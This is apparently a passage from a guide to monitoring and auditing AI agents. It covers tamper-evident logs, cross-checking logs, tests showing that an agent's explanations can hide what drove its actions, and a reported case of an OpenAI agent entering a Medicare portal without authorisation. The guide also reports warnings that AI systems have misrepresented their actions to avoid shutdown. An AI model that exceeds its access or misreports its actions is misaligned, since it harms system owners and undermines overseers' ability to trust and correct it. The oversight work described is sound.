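The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs. In the example, the gateway sends the records to a separate log store, which accepts new records but has no command to change or delete old ones. The agent has no credential for the store, and the people who administer the store do not administer the gateway or the servers. Someone who takes over the gateway can add false records but cannot erase the true ones from before the break-in.

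Linked hashes reveal changes made by someone who does get into the store. The store computes a hash for each record, and the input includes the hash of the record before it:

hash of record *n* = H(record *n*, hash of record *n* − 1)

H is the function that computes the hash. With hashes shortened to four characters, three records might look like this:

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
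|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Web shop restarted on server 12 | 52d0 | 7c1e |
| 102 | Deletion of /data/shop refused | 7c1e | a94b |
| 103 | Alert 5120 closed | a94b | 03f8 |

Suppose an intruder changes record 102 to hide the attempted deletion. Record 102's hash is no longer a94b, so it doesn't match the value stored in record 103. The intruder can correct record 103, but that changes its hash too, so they would have to correct every later record in the log.

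An intruder with full control of the store could recompute these hashes or cut off the last few records. To expose such changes, the store sends its latest hash every ten minutes to a system that other people run. The intruder can then rewrite at most the last ten minutes of records without anyone noticing. The hashes can't restore the original records, so the company also needs a backup. They also don't show that a record was true when the gateway wrote it.

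To check whether the gateway's records are accurate and complete, the team compares them with the servers' own logs. Suppose the gateway recorded 2,000 restarts in the 90 days and the servers recorded 2,003 under the agent's name. The team matches them by sequence number and finds three restarts that never passed through the gateway. Somebody may have stolen a credential, or a server may be accepting commands from elsewhere. A command that appears only in the gateway's log suggests a different problem, such as a lost message or a deleted entry on the server.

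An intruder with administrator rights on a server can delete log entries there, so each server should also send its entries to the store immediately. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check an agent's reports against system logs. They warn that tools may operate outside the agent's own monitoring, which is another reason to check the systems those tools affect.

### Why a model's explanation is not proof

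The record shows that the agent restarted the database but not why. If the team asks the model, it will probably give a sensible answer, such as stuck connections in the logs. The model generates that answer as new text from the material in its context, so it may describe what led to the restart or only a likely reason for an engineer to restart a database. If a visitor planted an instruction in the logs, the same instruction can shape the explanation.

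Notes the model wrote before acting are somewhat better evidence than notes written afterward, because it could not adapt them to the outcome, but they are still its own account. The agencies warn that some AI systems have given false information or misrepresented their actions to avoid being shut down or constrained. They recommend flagging differences between what an agent says it intends to do and what it does.

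The team can learn more by restoring the text that the model read that night and running the same model version 20 times on copied servers, then 20 more times with one suspicious log line removed. Suppose the model restarts the database in 17 runs with the line and in two without it, but its explanations mention only stuck connections. The line clearly had a strong influence that the explanations left out. Because a model can act differently on identical input, the team can learn from this test what makes a restart more likely, but not what caused the one at 02:15. The test also requires the full transcript, which is another reason to keep filtered copies.

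### The Medicare portal breach of 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, and the Australian government didn't know for almost three months. The agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. It had no right to enter the non-public part of the portal, so this was not a case of an operations agent with too many permissions. But it shows how long an unauthorised action can go unnoticed by both the organisation that runs an agent and the one whose system it enters.

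Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents the government released on 23 November. The dates are in eastern Australian time, and it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | At most 54 |
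| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency takes the portal offline | 88 |

According to OpenAI's email, the model sent commands through the portal's public interface without logging in, and the server ran them. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

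The delay was still risky because the flaw remained open for 88 days, and anyone else who found it could have used it with worse intentions. At least 29 of those days passed after OpenAI had recorded the incident. OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it was better to inform those affected even with partial information.

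The portal's own monitoring also failed to detect the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. After receiving the email, Services Australia searched its logs to check that the model had done nothing beyond what OpenAI described. The invented company makes the same comparison of two logs, but Services Australia began its comparison only after 83 days.

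Searching old records is also expensive. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of test and training runs. It later spent more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases. That sum covers far more than the Medicare breach; OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. A company whose agent takes 200 actions a night can compare its logs every morning for almost nothing.

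Later evidence contradicted some early statements. In September, Marles said that the agent's contacts with three other government websites appeared entirely normal. According to documents released in November, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare. OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and some of that data was not public. The invented company should therefore treat its first finding about an incident as provisional and keep the records until the investigation ends.

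On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* quotes Albanese as saying that they include mandatory reporting by AI companies. However, EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations ask officials to consider such a duty and set no rule or starting date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, along with a regulator that can impose penalties.

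### Events that should trigger an audit

If the company audits its agent every 90 days, excess access that appears at a random time will go unchecked for 45 days on average. Certain events should therefore trigger an immediate check. The agencies recommend logging every change of identity or privilege, and the company can use that log to trigger some of these checks automatically.

| Event | What to check |
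|---|---|
| A new model, tool, data source or permission | The whole audit, while the agent repeats its test stages |
| A change to a role, a group or a tool server's account | The effective authority of every agent that can reach it |
| An agent's owner changes jobs or leaves | The agent's entry in the inventory and every exception the owner approved |
| The agent requests something far outside its scope | What it had read before the request, and whether other sessions read the same text |
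| The gateway's log and a server's log disagree | Every use of the credential involved |
| Somebody uses emergency access | Accounts, firewall rules and credentials left behind |
| A supplier or outsider reports a breach | The credentials that the supplier or the affected system held |
| An agent does nothing for 30 days | Whether the company still needs it |

Most of these events call for only one or two of the audit's six steps. When the administrator added "support staff" to the "change managers" group, checking that one role would have found the path to the configuration of 40 servers the same day. The limits also need some tolerance, because the team would soon ignore the warnings if every misspelled file path started an investigation. A single refused command that resembles a permitted one can wait for the morning comparison.

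Someone needs to be available at all hours to read reports from outside. OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia had set up for security tips from the public, and the security team didn't see it for almost 36 hours. The invented company can set up its own security address so that incoming messages alert the on-call engineer without relying on the agent.
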